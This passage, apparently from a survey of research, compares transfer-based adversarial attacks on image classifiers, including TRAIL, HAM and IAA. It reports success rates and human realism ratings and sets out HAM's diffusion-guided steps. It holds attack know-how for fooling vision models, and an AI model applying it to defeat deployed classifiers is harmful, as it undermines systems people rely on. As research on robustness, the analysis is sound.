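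GA-DMI-FSA fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 108 of 2,966 photographs, or 3.6%. Fifty people gave these images an average rating of −0.52 and real photographs 0.49. The images failed the equivalence test, but the gap of 1.01 was slightly smaller than AdvPP's 1.11, even though AdvPP had full access to the victim. A transfer attack therefore need not look worse than a white-box one at very low success rates, but how it would look at a success rate of 50% is unknown. GA-DMI-FSA stops at the smallest change that fools its group of networks, so it will usually stop too early if those networks are easier to fool than the victim.

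### Does staying near natural images help?

Some researchers turn the expected trade-off around and argue that an attack transfers *better* if it stays close to the distribution of natural images. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, give the reasoning. Like the simplest version of AdvPP, an attack with a penalty on size in effect maximises a product,

p(y₁ | x + δ) · exp(−λ‖δ‖)

where y₁ is the wrong label. The second factor gives all perturbations of one size the same weight, whether they look like fur or like static. What the perturbation contains therefore comes entirely from the surrogate, and it transfers only if the target happens to respond to the same patterns. A generative model in place of the second factor would favour patterns that occur in real photographs, which other networks are more likely to have learned.

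The argument is plausible, and it agrees with the view of Ilyas and colleagues that different networks learn similar features from natural data. But it supports only the use of natural *features*, which is a weaker requirement than staying on the natural *distribution*. TRAIL depends on this difference. It argues that an ordinary diffusion model is a poor fit because the ideal adversarial image mixes natural content with features of other classes, and such mixtures are unusual among photographs.

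TRAIL therefore adjusts the diffusion model to each picture before attacking. It changes the model's weights to lower the sum of two losses, one that falls as the surrogate becomes less confident in the right label and another that measures the squared pixel difference from the original. It then adds noise to the picture for t* steps and removes it with the adjusted model, steering each denoising step towards misclassification. In the paper's tests, the resulting images transfer better than those from earlier attacks.

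The choice of t* involves the same trade-off. A larger t* adds more noise, which gives the model more freedom to put adversarial features into the picture but tends to keep less of the original. Xue and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the distance between the original and the result in the model's compressed space, and this limit grows with t*. This doesn't prove that the distance itself always grows, but they describe the trade-off between strength and stealth as real.

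Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, aim more directly at the manifold. In attacks such as ACA, which alter the latent only once, small errors can build up during the remaining steps, and they suspect that this harms both the picture and the attack. Their method, HAM, makes a small change at every step instead:

1. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss and combine it with earlier gradients, as momentum does.
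2. Remove the part of the gradient that points along the noise the model predicts, because theory suggests that this direction leads off the manifold.
3. Move the latent according to the sign of what remains, with smaller moves as the noise level falls.
4. Rescale the latent so that each channel has the same mean and variance as the unattacked picture's latent at that step.
5. Denoise by one step, without a text prompt, and repeat.

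Wang and colleagues report that HAM improves transfer by 10–20% against ordinary networks and by more than 10.5% against defended ones. They also report that LPIPS improves by 16.7% and FID falls by 1.0 to 1.2. Because transfer and both image measures improve, HAM's better transfer doesn't simply come from making the attacks easier to see, although a change of about one point in FID is small.

It is less clear whether the manifold explains the results. Momentum improves transfer without any generative model, and spreading the attack over many steps might too. The second and third steps can also still move the image off the supposed manifold. For example, if the gradient is (3, 1) and the predicted noise is (1, 2), removing the part of the gradient along the noise leaves (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the noise. Taking the signs gives (1, −1), which is not perpendicular to the noise, so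 the move again has a part that leads off the manifold. The rescaling in the fourth step controls only averages and spreads, which many unnatural pictures could match.

One attack in the benchmark of Zhao and colleagues, the "intrinsic adversarial attack" (IAA), is based on the opposite theory, that an example transfers because it *disturbs* the data distribution. IAA tunes the surrogate so that its gradients point in a direction that does this. Its average success rate on the four undefended networks was 83%, compared with 54% for PGD, and its FID was high, at 145, so changes evidently don't have to look natural to transfer.

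Using a diffusion model does not ensure transfer either. AdvPP, DiffAttack and ACA all rely on diffusion models, but among SCOOTER's successful images, the four ordinary networks misclassified on average 12% of AdvPP's, 36% of DiffAttack's and 68% of ACA's. People rated AdvPP's images, which transferred least, as the most real, but they rated ACA's, which transferred most, as more real than DiffAttack's. ACA largely redraws the photograph, though, so some of its transfer may come from images that no longer clearly show the correct class.
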